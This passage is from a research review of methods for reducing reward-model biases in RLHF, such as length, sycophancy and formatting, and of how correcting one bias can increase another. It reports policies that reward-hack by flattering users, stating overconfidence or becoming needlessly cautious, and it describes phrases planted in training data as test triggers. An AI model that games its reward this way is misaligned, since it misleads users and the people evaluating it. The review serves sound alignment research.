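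The conditional penalty does not always work better than the unconditional one. In another experiment, the researchers built sets of reviews in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food. On restaurant reviews, policies trained with the conditional penalty classified at least 97% of reviews correctly, whether or not the topic came up. On film reviews, the same penalty lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%.

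### Splitting the features in two

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, needs no bias labels. It compresses the network's features into two summaries, one of 128 values for quality and one of 512 values for everything else. The reward head receives only the quality summary. Besides the Bradley–Terry loss, training has three other parts:

- KL penalties compress both summaries, as in InfoRM but with a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.1.
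- A decoder has to reconstruct the original features from the two summaries together, so information missing from one has to go into the other.
- An extra head tries to predict the preferred answer from the second summary. Training reverses this head's gradient before it reaches the rest of the network, which therefore learns to remove anything predictive from that summary.

This loss does not distinguish quality from a bias that predicts the labels. If flattery predicts the labels, the reversed gradient pushes it out of the second summary, while the Bradley–Terry and reconstruction losses both favour keeping it in the first. Only the compression of the first summary works against keeping it there.

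Yang and colleagues prove that the quality features are recoverable, but their theorem assumes that the data come from several environments. The bias must vary between environments while the link between quality and reward stays the same, and the learned quality features must not depend on the environment. The training loss contains no environment labels, so it does not enforce this last condition.

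CausalRM's scores nevertheless varied little with length in the researchers' tests. They grouped chosen answers to mathematics problems by length and calculated the average score of each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM on a normalised scale, compared with 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, although both the MMD penalty and ODIN had used length during training.

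To test for sycophancy, they added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. At test time, they added it to each answer with a 30% probability, whether the answer was chosen or rejected. The ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than a version trained on unaltered data. The drop was 4.0 points for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

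The ordinary model's loss is surprisingly large. If the opening was added to each answer independently, exactly one answer had it in 42% of test pairs. A reward model that always preferred the answer with the opening in those pairs and judged the rest normally would lose only about 9 points. The planted opening therefore probably also reduced how much the model learned about the content of the answers.

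The opening does not flatter anyone, despite the test's name. The researchers also used fixed pairs for this test, but they ran PPO against reward models trained on unaltered data. In those runs, the policy's mathematical accuracy rose with its reward.

It is unclear how much the split itself contributes. Replacing the two summaries with one raised the length deviation from 0.03 to 0.14, but this version's accuracy figures are identical to those of InfoRM, which used a KL weight 100 times as large, so the difference could come partly from stronger compression. When the researchers removed both KL penalties from the full method, accuracy on the planted opening fell from 70.6% to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing. That fits the argument that compression keeps the bias out of the quality summary.

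### When a split has a guarantee

Ng and colleagues set out conditions under which a split provably works. In the first version of their method, CARD, developers name an attribute, such as the presence of a flattering phrase. A network compresses each text into two sets of variables, from which a decoder can reconstruct the text. The reward model uses only one set, which must be statistically independent of the attribute.

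The guarantee assumes that the text fully determines its hidden variables, and that the probability of any event involving the biased variables changes with the attribute. Under these assumptions, CARD can recover all the information that is independent of the attribute. But if accurate answers tend to be longer, accuracy is not independent of length, and the method would treat it as part of the bias.

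The second version requires no named attribute, but it needs labels from several people whose tastes differ. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of hidden variables, that everyone values every aspect of quality, and that no bias is shared by everyone. If one annotator values accuracy and length and another values accuracy and lists, the variable they share is accuracy, but if both also like length, the method treats length as part of quality. Ensembles have the same limitation, except that their shared errors are in the reward models rather than the annotators.

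Labels from language models may often violate this condition. Bharadwaj and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare ordinary answers with sycophantic rewrites. The models chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

On text, Ng and colleagues tested only the version of CARD with a named attribute. They planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in training data and varied how often it appeared in the test data. At the worst setting, CARD's accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for Wang and colleagues' penalty, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. All the methods used small reward models built on BERT, an older language model, and the researchers did not train a policy.

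### Adding answers to other prompts

Developers can also change the preference pairs, rather than the loss, so that a bias no longer predicts the label. For each prompt, *RRM* takes the chosen and rejected answers from two other random prompts. These four borrowed answers and the prompt's own two make 14 new pairs. The prompt's own answer is labelled the winner in the eight pairs that match it with a borrowed one, and the six pairs of borrowed answers are labelled ties. A long, list-filled answer that wins on its own prompt therefore loses or ties on others.

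Many of these pairs are so easy that a reward model learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues randomly selected half of the pairs and kept only those for which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Adding these pairs increased the training data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

The method assumes that a bias does not depend on the prompt. This is true of bold text, which looks the same under any question, but not of agreement with the user's opinion, which depends on the prompt that states the opinion. Even a bias that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as one towards length, could survive. A reward model could fit all the new pairs by preferring on-topic answers to off-topic ones and scoring two off-topic answers equally, while still preferring the longer of two on-topic answers.

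With best-of-64 selection, the added pairs cut the average length of the selected answers from 2,992 to 1,770 characters and raised their win rate against GPT-4, not adjusted for length, from 57.6% to 63.0%. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Removing the tied pairs made little difference to a policy trained with direct preference optimisation, although these pairs target prompt-independent features most directly.

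Liu and colleagues also planted "Sure, here is the response:" in 10% of the chosen answers. They then added this opening to some of the 8 or 64 candidate answers and used each reward model to select the best. *RRM* selected answers with the opening less often than the ordinary reward model did.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also look for information that ties an answer to its prompt. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's features from the answer's features, using four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The answers to each prompt differ in style but respond to the same request, so the decoder learns to rely on what they have in common. A small reconstruction error suggests that an answer addresses the prompt.

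The error was smaller for a good answer than for a stylistic rewrite of it 87.7% of the time. But it distinguished chosen from rejected answers no better than chance, so by itself it is a poor measure of quality. Lu and colleagues raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8% by adding the error as a term in the reward model's loss. The decoder can treat refusals of harmful requests as off-topic, so the researchers switch the term off when the chosen answer's error is much larger than the rejected one's.

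### Adding biased versions of rejected answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues target one named bias at a time. They find preference pairs in which neither answer shows the bias, have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, and keep the chosen answer as the preferred one. Further training an existing reward model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, teaches it that the added feature does not make an answer better.

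The researchers compared the reward models' choices with human majority votes on 100 pairs for each of five biases. The table gives the change in the share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the human majority.

| Bias | Change in disagreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

On average, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The two increases may have occurred because the biased answer loses in every new pair, so a reward model can learn to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it. The original models already preferred sycophantic answers less often than people did and lists about as often, so the added training may have pushed both rates too low. The increases are small for a test with 100 pairs per bias, and the researchers did not train a policy to see whether the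 changes carried over to it.

### What planted biases can show

The methods differ in the help they need and in how directly anyone has tested them.

| Method | Needed besides preference pairs | Bias in the tests | Tested on a policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | Nothing | Random label errors | PPO |
| DIR | A bias label for each pair | Planted phrase and formatting, natural length | PPO, for length only |
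| Causal Rewards | A bias label for each answer | Planted phrase and topics, natural length | PPO |
| CausalRM | Nothing | Planted opening, natural length | PPO, without the planted opening |
| CARD | A bias label, or several annotators | Planted phrase and topics | No |
| RRM | Nothing | Planted opening, natural length | Best-of-n, direct preference optimisation |
| CARP | Several answers to each prompt | Stylistic rewrites | Best-of-n |
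| Counterfactual pairs | A named bias and a model to add it | Five biases learned from real data | No |

A planted bias makes an experiment easy to interpret, because the researchers control its strength and know which answers contain it. If a reward model scores an answer higher when the same text is in bold, it is clearly making an error. Failure on such a test is strong evidence against a method.

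Success in these tests is harder to repeat with natural flattery. A program could delete "Yes, you are right." from every answer, but flattery can also be praise for a weak argument or silence about a mistake. Methods that need bias labels had perfect ones here, whereas people or classifiers would have to label natural flattery, and they make errors.

The researchers also added the phrases after the annotators had made their choices, so the phrases could not have influenced them. Natural flattery may have decided some of those choices, and it often comes mixed with courtesy that users reasonably value. With natural flattery, as with length, developers have to decide how much of the preference to remove, which they don't have to do with a planted phrase.

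## Correcting one bias can increase another

The methods in the previous two sections target one bias or a few, and their tests mostly check whether those biases shrink. Few check whether another bias grows once a policy optimises the corrected score. This is easiest to study with corrections that developers apply to a finished reward model, because they change one thing and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

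### Corrections after training

The simplest correction uses only the scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They fit a smooth curve of score against length over a large set of answers, then subtract the curve's value from each score. Suppose a long answer scores 2.0 and a short one 1.5, and the curve predicts 1.2 and 0.4 for answers of those lengths. The corrected scores are 0.8 and 1.1, so the short answer now ranks higher. The method needs no labels or training and processed 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one CPU.

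Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length on RewardBench fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A version that also subtracts a fixed penalty per character raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points. When Huang and colleagues used corrected scores to label data for direct preference optimisation, the length-adjusted win rate rose by about 9.5 points for a Llama policy and 7 for a Gemma policy. But the method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If the longer answers in the set are better, the curve also includes that difference, and the correction subtracts it.

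Fein and colleagues instead change the features that reach the reward head. To find a direction for length, they take the average features of wordy correct answers to school mathematics problems, subtract the average for concise correct answers and scale the result to a length of 1. With p for this direction and z for an answer's features, the corrected features are

z′ = z − (p · z) p

If the reward head is linear with weights w, the corrected score w · z′ equals (w − (w · p) p) · z, so removing a direction from every answer's features has the same effect as removing it once from the reward head's weights.

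Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer and harder benchmark, only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Other directions carry more useful information. In one test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the level the reward model preferred and the answer's correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing half of each direction left the second model's correlation unchanged.

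When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred it 24 to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise judged correctly. No linear edit reduced this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss.

HARVE, the method that Liu and colleagues tested on RewardHackBench, edits the reward head directly. For each of the three or four kinds of attack that fool a reward model most, it collects the pairs in which the hacked answer scored higher and averages the difference in features between the hacked answer and the good one. If P projects onto the space spanned by these directions, the new weights are

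w′ = w − αPw

At α = 1, the directions have no effect on the reward head's output. The researchers chose α on a small development set, and the chosen values ran from 1.1 to 2.5. Any value above 1 reverses the original preference. At 2.5, the head's weight along these directions is −1.5 times its original value.

Accuracy on the targeted attacks rose by 15 to 36 points, depending on the reward model. On the other attacks, average accuracy rose for five models and fell for three, by at most 1.9 points. Some losses were larger on another benchmark, RM-Bench, where one 3-billion-parameter model lost 7 points on the mathematics questions and a smaller model lost 7 points on the code questions.

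Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons throughout the network. They look for neurons whose activity correlates with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. During scoring, they hold these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. The edits mostly helped or made no difference, but both reward models became slightly less accurate on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. The researchers suggest that the corrections for different biases may interfere with one another.

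*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds a bank of edits to the reward head and chooses among them for each new set of answers. The bank covers length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For each attribute, a small encoder learns to detect it from measured differences between answers and from deliberate rewrites, such as a longer version of the same answer. Each edit is made as strong as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs within a set limit. The method then ranks the edits by how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and by how much each edit would change the scores, and applies up to four. This ranking needs no preference labels, but it cannot distinguish a bias from a justified preference, since both make scores vary with the attribute.

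BiasReducer improved accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, averaged over five reward models. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, was on pairs from a public voting site in which people's choices went against style. Always applying the sycophancy edit raised accuracy on those pairs by only 5 points.

### When a correction reverses the bias

If the wrong answer in a benchmark is always the one favoured by style, correcting against style improves the score even when the correction is excessive. RM-Bench can expose overcorrection because it has an easy part, where the better answer is more polished, and a hard part, where the worse answer is more polished. Shinoda and colleagues used it to compare their neuron edits with the length curve of Huang and colleagues. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and the overall figure includes a third part where style is balanced.

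| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama-based), none | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, length curve | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, neuron edits | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| GRM (Gemma-based), none | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, length curve | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM, neuron edits | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

The length curve switched FsfairX's preference from polished answers to plain ones without changing its overall accuracy. On GRM, it made accuracy on the two parts almost equal. The neuron edits avoided such swings mainly because they changed very little. The RM-Bench results for HARVE and BiasReducer cover only the hard part, so they don't show whether those edits overcorrected.

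### A two-feature example

All these tests use a fixed audit distribution. *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), by Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and colleagues, instead examines how a correction affects the policy that optimises the corrected score. Lamparth and Fein also led the earlier work on removing directions.

Their argument relies on features of answers being correlated. Suppose an answer has two spurious features, length and confidence. In the starting policy, each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation ρ between them is −0.5, because hedges and caveats make an answer longer and less confident. The reward model gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence, and the KL penalty has a weight λ of 1.

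With normally distributed features and a linear reward, the ideal policy's exp(r/λ) factor leaves the spread of the features unchanged and moves their averages:

shift in length = (w_L + ρ · w_C) / λ

shift in confidence = (w_C + ρ · w_L) / λ

Here w_L and w_C are the reward model's weights on length and confidence. A correction now sets w_L to zero and leaves w_C alone.

| | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
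|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the correction | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the increase in confidence, although confidence has the same weight in the reward model as before. When both were rewarded, the policy could raise its reward by writing more confidently or at greater length, but longer answers tended to be less confident, so increasing one limited the other. Without the reward for length, that limit is gone, and length ends up below its starting point because confident answers are usually short. The variance of the reward over the starting policy's answers is 1 both before and after, so a stronger overall reward does not explain the change.

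The direction of the side effect depends on the sign of the correlation. If longer answers were more confident, with a correlation of +0.5, both features would shift by 1.5 before the correction. Removing the weight on length would then reduce both biases, to 0.5 for length and 1.0 for confidence.

### Six possible outcomes

To judge whether the policy has improved, suppose that users care only about a third feature, accuracy. The reward model gives accuracy a weight of 1, and accuracy is uncorrelated with confidence. Removing the weight on length then changes average accuracy by the negative of the correlation between length and accuracy. Every row of the table uses the same reward model and correction, and only the correlations in the starting policy differ.

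| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Neutral substitution |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

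In a contaminated success, users get better answers, but the policy also exploits another bias more than before. In substitution, another bias changes and quality does not improve. Overcorrection lowers quality without changing another bias, for example because the longer answers contained useful steps. "No effect" means that quality and the other biases stay the same, although the answers still become shorter.

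The direction of each change matters as much as the label, because the formal definition counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. If length and overconfidence are positively correlated, a correction that reduced both would count as contaminated or as substitution, even though most developers would welcome that result.

The outcome can also depend on which answers a developer uses to fit the correction. In a simulation, the researchers gave the reward model an extra term for the square of length, so that its preference for length grew as answers got longer. When they fitted the correction on typical answers, it subtracted a reward for length, and quality fell by 0.10. When they fitted it on much shorter answers, the estimated effect of length on reward was negative, so the correction added a reward for length, and quality rose by 0.14. They repeated each case 50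 times with reward models trained on 100,000 simulated preferences, and the outcome matched the formula every time.

### Why a fixed test set cannot distinguish the outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* contains two theorems about detecting these outcomes. The first concerns scores calculated on an audit distribution. According to this theorem, the same reward model, correction, KL weight and audit set can lead to success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the starting policy.

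The rows in the table of outcomes differ only in how features occur together in the answers that the policy writes. A developer who tests the corrected reward model on a public benchmark therefore cannot tell which row describes their own policy. The benchmark's answers and their scores are the same in every row, and so are the ranking accuracy, the correlation with length and any other figure calculated from them. Knowing the true quality of every benchmark answer does not help, because those values are also the same in every row.

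The theorem applies when the audit answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy, as they do in standard benchmarks. A developer with many answers of known quality from the starting policy could weight each one by exp(r/λ) to estimate the optimised policy's averages. This would work for mild optimisation, but after strong optimisation a handful of answers would dominate the estimate.

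The theorem also proves only that a fixed test can mislead, not how often it does. Other results suggest that this is not rare. In one study that the researchers review, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. Shinoda and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter reward model beat much smaller ones on two benchmarks, but Llama policies trained on its labels did no better than those trained on labels from a 2-billion-parameter model with neuron edits. The length-adjusted win rate was 40.6% with the larger model's labels and 41.9% with the smaller model's.

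Ranking accuracy also doesn't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings intact, but it has the same effect on the policy as halving the KL weight. Corrections often change this scale. If the correlation in the two-feature example were −0.8 instead of −0.5, removing the weight on length would raise the variance of the reward from 0.4 to 1. The larger scale would then move the policy further from its starting point, regardless of which bias the developer removed.

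According to the second theorem, a developer can identify the outcome by comparing two policies, one optimised against the original reward model and one against the corrected model. The comparison uses the average quality and the average of each spurious feature in each policy's answers. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes. In practice they are hard to obtain. The developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality on the policies' own answers and a list of every feature that might change. A clean result does not rule out changes in features missing from the list. Averages can also hide changes. For example, average confidence could stay the same if half the answers became overconfident and the other half excessively cautious.

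### A length penalty that raised confidence

The researchers looked for substitution in an actual training run. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on prompts from a public preference dataset. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model provided the scores, from which they subtracted a length penalty:

reward = score − c · (number of tokens / 100)

They set c to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting, for 600 steps each. The table compares the averages with no penalty (c = 0) and with the strongest penalty (c = 8).

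| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence that the policy states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | unchanged | unchanged |

The third row gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence carries no information about correctness. The policies became more confident, but their confidence became less informative and they answered far fewer factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning alone.

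A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called this a success. Answers were 17% shorter, and MMLU showed no cost.

The researchers classify the result as harmful substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher. This fits the two-feature example, but the experiment does not isolate the mechanism. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and a policy penalised for length may lose accuracy by leaving out useful steps. A run that penalised length and also removed the reward for confidence could have separated the two explanations.

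The penalty may also have been unnecessary. Fein and colleagues had found a bias against wordy answers in some reward models, including this one, and the penalty pushed further in the same direction, at least in mathematics. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an untested length penalty can do harm than that correcting a real length bias will.

A different measurement suggests that length is also linked to sycophancy. The researchers collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were on average 125 characters shorter than answers that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. A reward for brevity might therefore favour answers that tell people they were right. In the GRPO runs, however, the penalty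 did not significantly change the measure of sycophancy. When two features are correlated, correcting one bias can increase the other, but other pressures in the reward can outweigh this effect.

### Two published corrections tested again

*Reward Bias Substitution* also newly tests the length curve of Huang and colleagues and the removed direction of Fein and colleagues on five reward models. The models used best-of-n to select answers to school mathematics problems and to prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions.

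The length curve worked very well by the usual measure, reducing the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all AlpacaEval answers together. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of them, this bias was stronger than their original length bias. On the mathematics problems, all five models ended up favouring longer answers, and for the four newer ones this bias was stronger than the original.

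ODIN's near-zero correlation had the same weakness. A curve fitted across prompts also picks up differences between prompts, so subtracting it can leave the preference for length among responses to the same prompt too small, too large or reversed.

On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate of the selected answers fell for two reward models and rose for two others. On mathematics, the answers selected by one model became 3.6 points less accurate. Two of the losses exceeded the margin of error.

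Removing the direction worked better. On AlpacaEval, with 64 candidate answers to each of 512 prompts, the average correlation within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate rose for four of the five reward models. On the mathematics problems, the correlation fell from 0.08 to 0.01 and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For AlpacaEval, the researchers had fitted a new direction on 293 other prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, because the choice of fitting data affected the result, as it had in their simulation.

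These results count against the strongest reading of the theory, that correcting a single bias always backfires. A correction fitted on the right kind of answers usually helped. But the tests did not measure the confidence or sycophancy of the selected answers, so the four improvements could be clean or contaminated successes, and the losses could be overcorrection or substitution. The re-test does show that a correlation measured across a whole test set can make a correction look successful when the selected answers have become worse.

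### What 30 studies measured

The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to establish a clean success. The works fall into three groups:

- Five show quality falling in at least one setting. For two of these, the length curve and the removed direction, the evidence comes from the new test.
- Twelve report that quality improved in an optimised policy, but do not report what happened to a stated list of other biases.
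- Thirteen do not measure the change in an optimised policy's quality at all.

No work in the survey measured the confidence of an optimised policy, although a length correction is likely to affect it. This gap does not imply that the twelve methods that improved policies caused hidden harm, and some may well have removed one bias without increasing another.

### Whether disentangled training has the same problem

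The GRPO experiment used a fixed length penalty. It did not test a reward model like ODIN, whose quality head is trained to be uncorrelated with length. Removing the correlation is different from giving length a weight of zero, and the two-feature example shows how the results differ.

Suppose that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 in the training answers as well, and that the quality head still gives confidence a weight of 1. Its score is uncorrelated with length if it gives length a weight of 0.5, because 0.5 + (−0.5) · 1 = 0. Optimising this score leaves average length unchanged and raises average confidence by 0.75.

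| | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight on length removed | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Score uncorrelated with length | 0 | 0.75 |

In this example, removing the correlation avoids pushing length below its starting point but only halves the side effect on confidence. A real quality head could do better or worse, since training can also change how much weight it gives to confidence. The calculation also assumes that the correlation is the same in the training answers and the policy's answers. If it differs, a score uncorrelated with length in training can still change the length of the policy's answers.

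Correcting several biases at once leaves fewer features for optimization pressure to shift to. In the example, removing the weights on both length and confidence would leave both averages unchanged. Developers still need to know which biases to correct, and a third feature that correlates with length or confidence could change instead.

### Measuring the optimised policy

To detect such shifts, *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing each corrected reward model with best-of-n or a short reinforcement-learning run, using at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers should report quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as how the correction changed the spread of the scores. Best-of-n keeps the computation manageable because the original and corrected reward models can score the same candidate answers.

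The later work on BiasReducer comes close to this standard. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two policies, one against the original 7-billion-parameter reward model and one against the same model with the selected edits. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the answers for quality, from 1 to 10, and for needless verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy and training | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Mean length in words |
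|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

With the edited reward model, both policies wrote less padding and flattered users less than with the original, and quality was higher or about the same, so the edits did not reduce one of these biases by increasing the other. The reward model in this test was among those the edits had improved most on the benchmarks, so the others might improve less. The ratings also do not cover stated confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty.

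## Comparisons of the methods under the same conditions

The experiments described so far used different policies, preference data and judges, so comparing their results would not show which defence works best. A few research teams have trained one policy against several kinds of reward model with the same data and optimiser. Nearly all of them were also proposing their own method, which came first in each of the comparisons below, so their results are more useful for ranking the older methods against one another.

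### Dialogue and summaries with Llama3-8B

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison. Its own method, EPPO, changes the optimisation but not the reward model. The paper defines a layer's energy loss as the sum of the absolute values of its input features minus the same sum for its output features. Energy loss in the policy's final layer rises during PPO and is especially high for answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. EPPO therefore lowers the reward by an amount that grows as this energy loss moves away from its value in the starting policy.

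The policy was Llama3-8B. The reward models were trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations for dialogue, and on comparisons of Reddit summaries for summarization. The ensembles had five members, and WARM merged six reward models. GPT-4 compared each defence's answers with EPPO's, with each pair shown in both orders. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons EPPO won, then the percentage the other method won, and the rest were ties. The last column is the other method's average score over the four test sets, counting a tie as half a win, so 50 would mean it matched EPPO.

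| Method compared with EPPO | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 76 / 7 | 78 / 10 | 68 / 12 | 66 / 13 | 19 |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 59 / 11 | 46 / 21 | 51 / 20 | 57 / 18 | 32 |
| Ordinary, with length penalty | 69 / 9 | 52 / 18 | 58 / 16 | 46 / 22 | 30 |
| Ensemble, mean | 64 / 9 | 66 / 11 | 57 / 16 | 52 / 20 | 27 |
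| Ensemble, minimum | 48 / 15 | 63 / 13 | 45 / 23 | 56 / 18 | 32 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 59 / 10 | 64 / 12 | 49 / 21 | 40 / 24 | 32 |
| WARM | 56 / 11 | 57 / 15 | 53 / 19 | 43 / 23 | 32 |
| ODIN | 61 / 11 | 44 / 22 | 56 / 16 | 35 / 26 | 35 |
| InfoRM | 40 / 21 | 48 / 20 | 39 / 25 | 38 / 25 | 41 |

InfoRM came closest to EPPO, followed by ODIN. A single reward model with a KL penalty did as well on average as WARM or the better ensembles, which needed five or six reward models. But the ensembles and WARM ran with plain PPO, so the comparison didn't test ensembles with a small KL penalty, which is how Coste and colleagues had found they work best.

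The ranking of the methods also depended on the task. ODIN was the strongest of the older methods on harmless prompts and summaries, but it fell behind the minimum and WARM on helpful prompts. GPT-4's bias towards long answers could explain part of this difference, because the win rates are not adjusted for length and summaries are supposed to be short.

### The same methods with four policies

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, by an overlapping team, repeated most of this comparison with four policies, this time with InfoRM as the common opponent. Among the three ensemble rules, taking the minimum score did best with Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, while taking the mean did best with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. WARM averaged 28 or 29 with every policy, below all three ensemble rules.

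This contradicts the energy-loss comparison. The two papers come from overlapping teams and tested the same base model, Llama3-8B, on the same three sets of dialogue prompts. WARM scored 5 points more than the mean ensemble when both were compared with EPPO, but over 5 points less when both were compared with InfoRM. Since the order of two methods can reverse under such similar conditions, a gap of 5 points in either paper is weak evidence that one method is better.

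The results for the KL penalty were more consistent. On the two sets of safety prompts, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty scored 43 to 54 against InfoRM, and it beat InfoRM with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. On Anthropic's helpful prompts it scored 19 to 26, compared with 30 to 44 for the ensembles. Reward hacking in these experiments often made the policy needlessly cautious, which is a greater danger on safety prompts. The KL penalty limits that drift by keeping the policy near its starting point, but it also limits improvement on ordinary questions.

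### PURM against ensembles and RRM

Sun and colleagues built their reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-3B, with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue prompts. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with reference answers from GPT-4o. The table gives each policy's highest win rate and the training step at which it occurred. BRME is a reward model with several heads that uses the lowest score among them to restrain the reward.

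| Reward model | Highest win rate, % | Step |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before PPO) | 14.6 | – |
| Ordinary | 49.1 | 640 |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 47.0 | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, minimum | 50.3 | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, variance penalty | 47.8 | 896 |
| BRME | 40.7 | 832 |
| RRM | 49.2 | 576 |
| PURM | 54.7 | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline without raising the peak much, and two of the three peaked below the single model. The mean ensemble had the highest RewardBench accuracy of these reward models (84.8%, compared with 82.9% for the ordinary one), but its policy did not benefit. RRM's data augmentation made almost no difference to the peak, although it had produced large gains with best-of-n in its developers' tests.

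PURM's lead in win rate is clearer than its lead in the number of steps before its peak. Every step count in the table is a multiple of 64, so Sun and colleagues probably evaluated the policies every 64 steps. If so, PURM peaked only one evaluation later than the ensembles. They report a single figure for each method and no measure of variation between training runs.

### CausalRM on mathematics and dialogue

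The mathematics results from Yang and colleagues avoid biased judges, because a program can compare the policy's final answer with the known solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO three times for each reward model. For dialogue, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and had three language models compare the answers with those of the CausalRM policy. The dialogue columns again give average scores, with ties counted as half a win. GoalRM, a method not covered above, adds a contrastive loss that helps separate the features of preferred and rejected answers.

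| Reward model | Familiar mathematics, % correct | New mathematics, % correct | Dialogue, Qwen3-Max | Dialogue, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dialogue, Kimi-k2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before PPO) | 66.9 | 80.0 | 17 | 23 | 24 |
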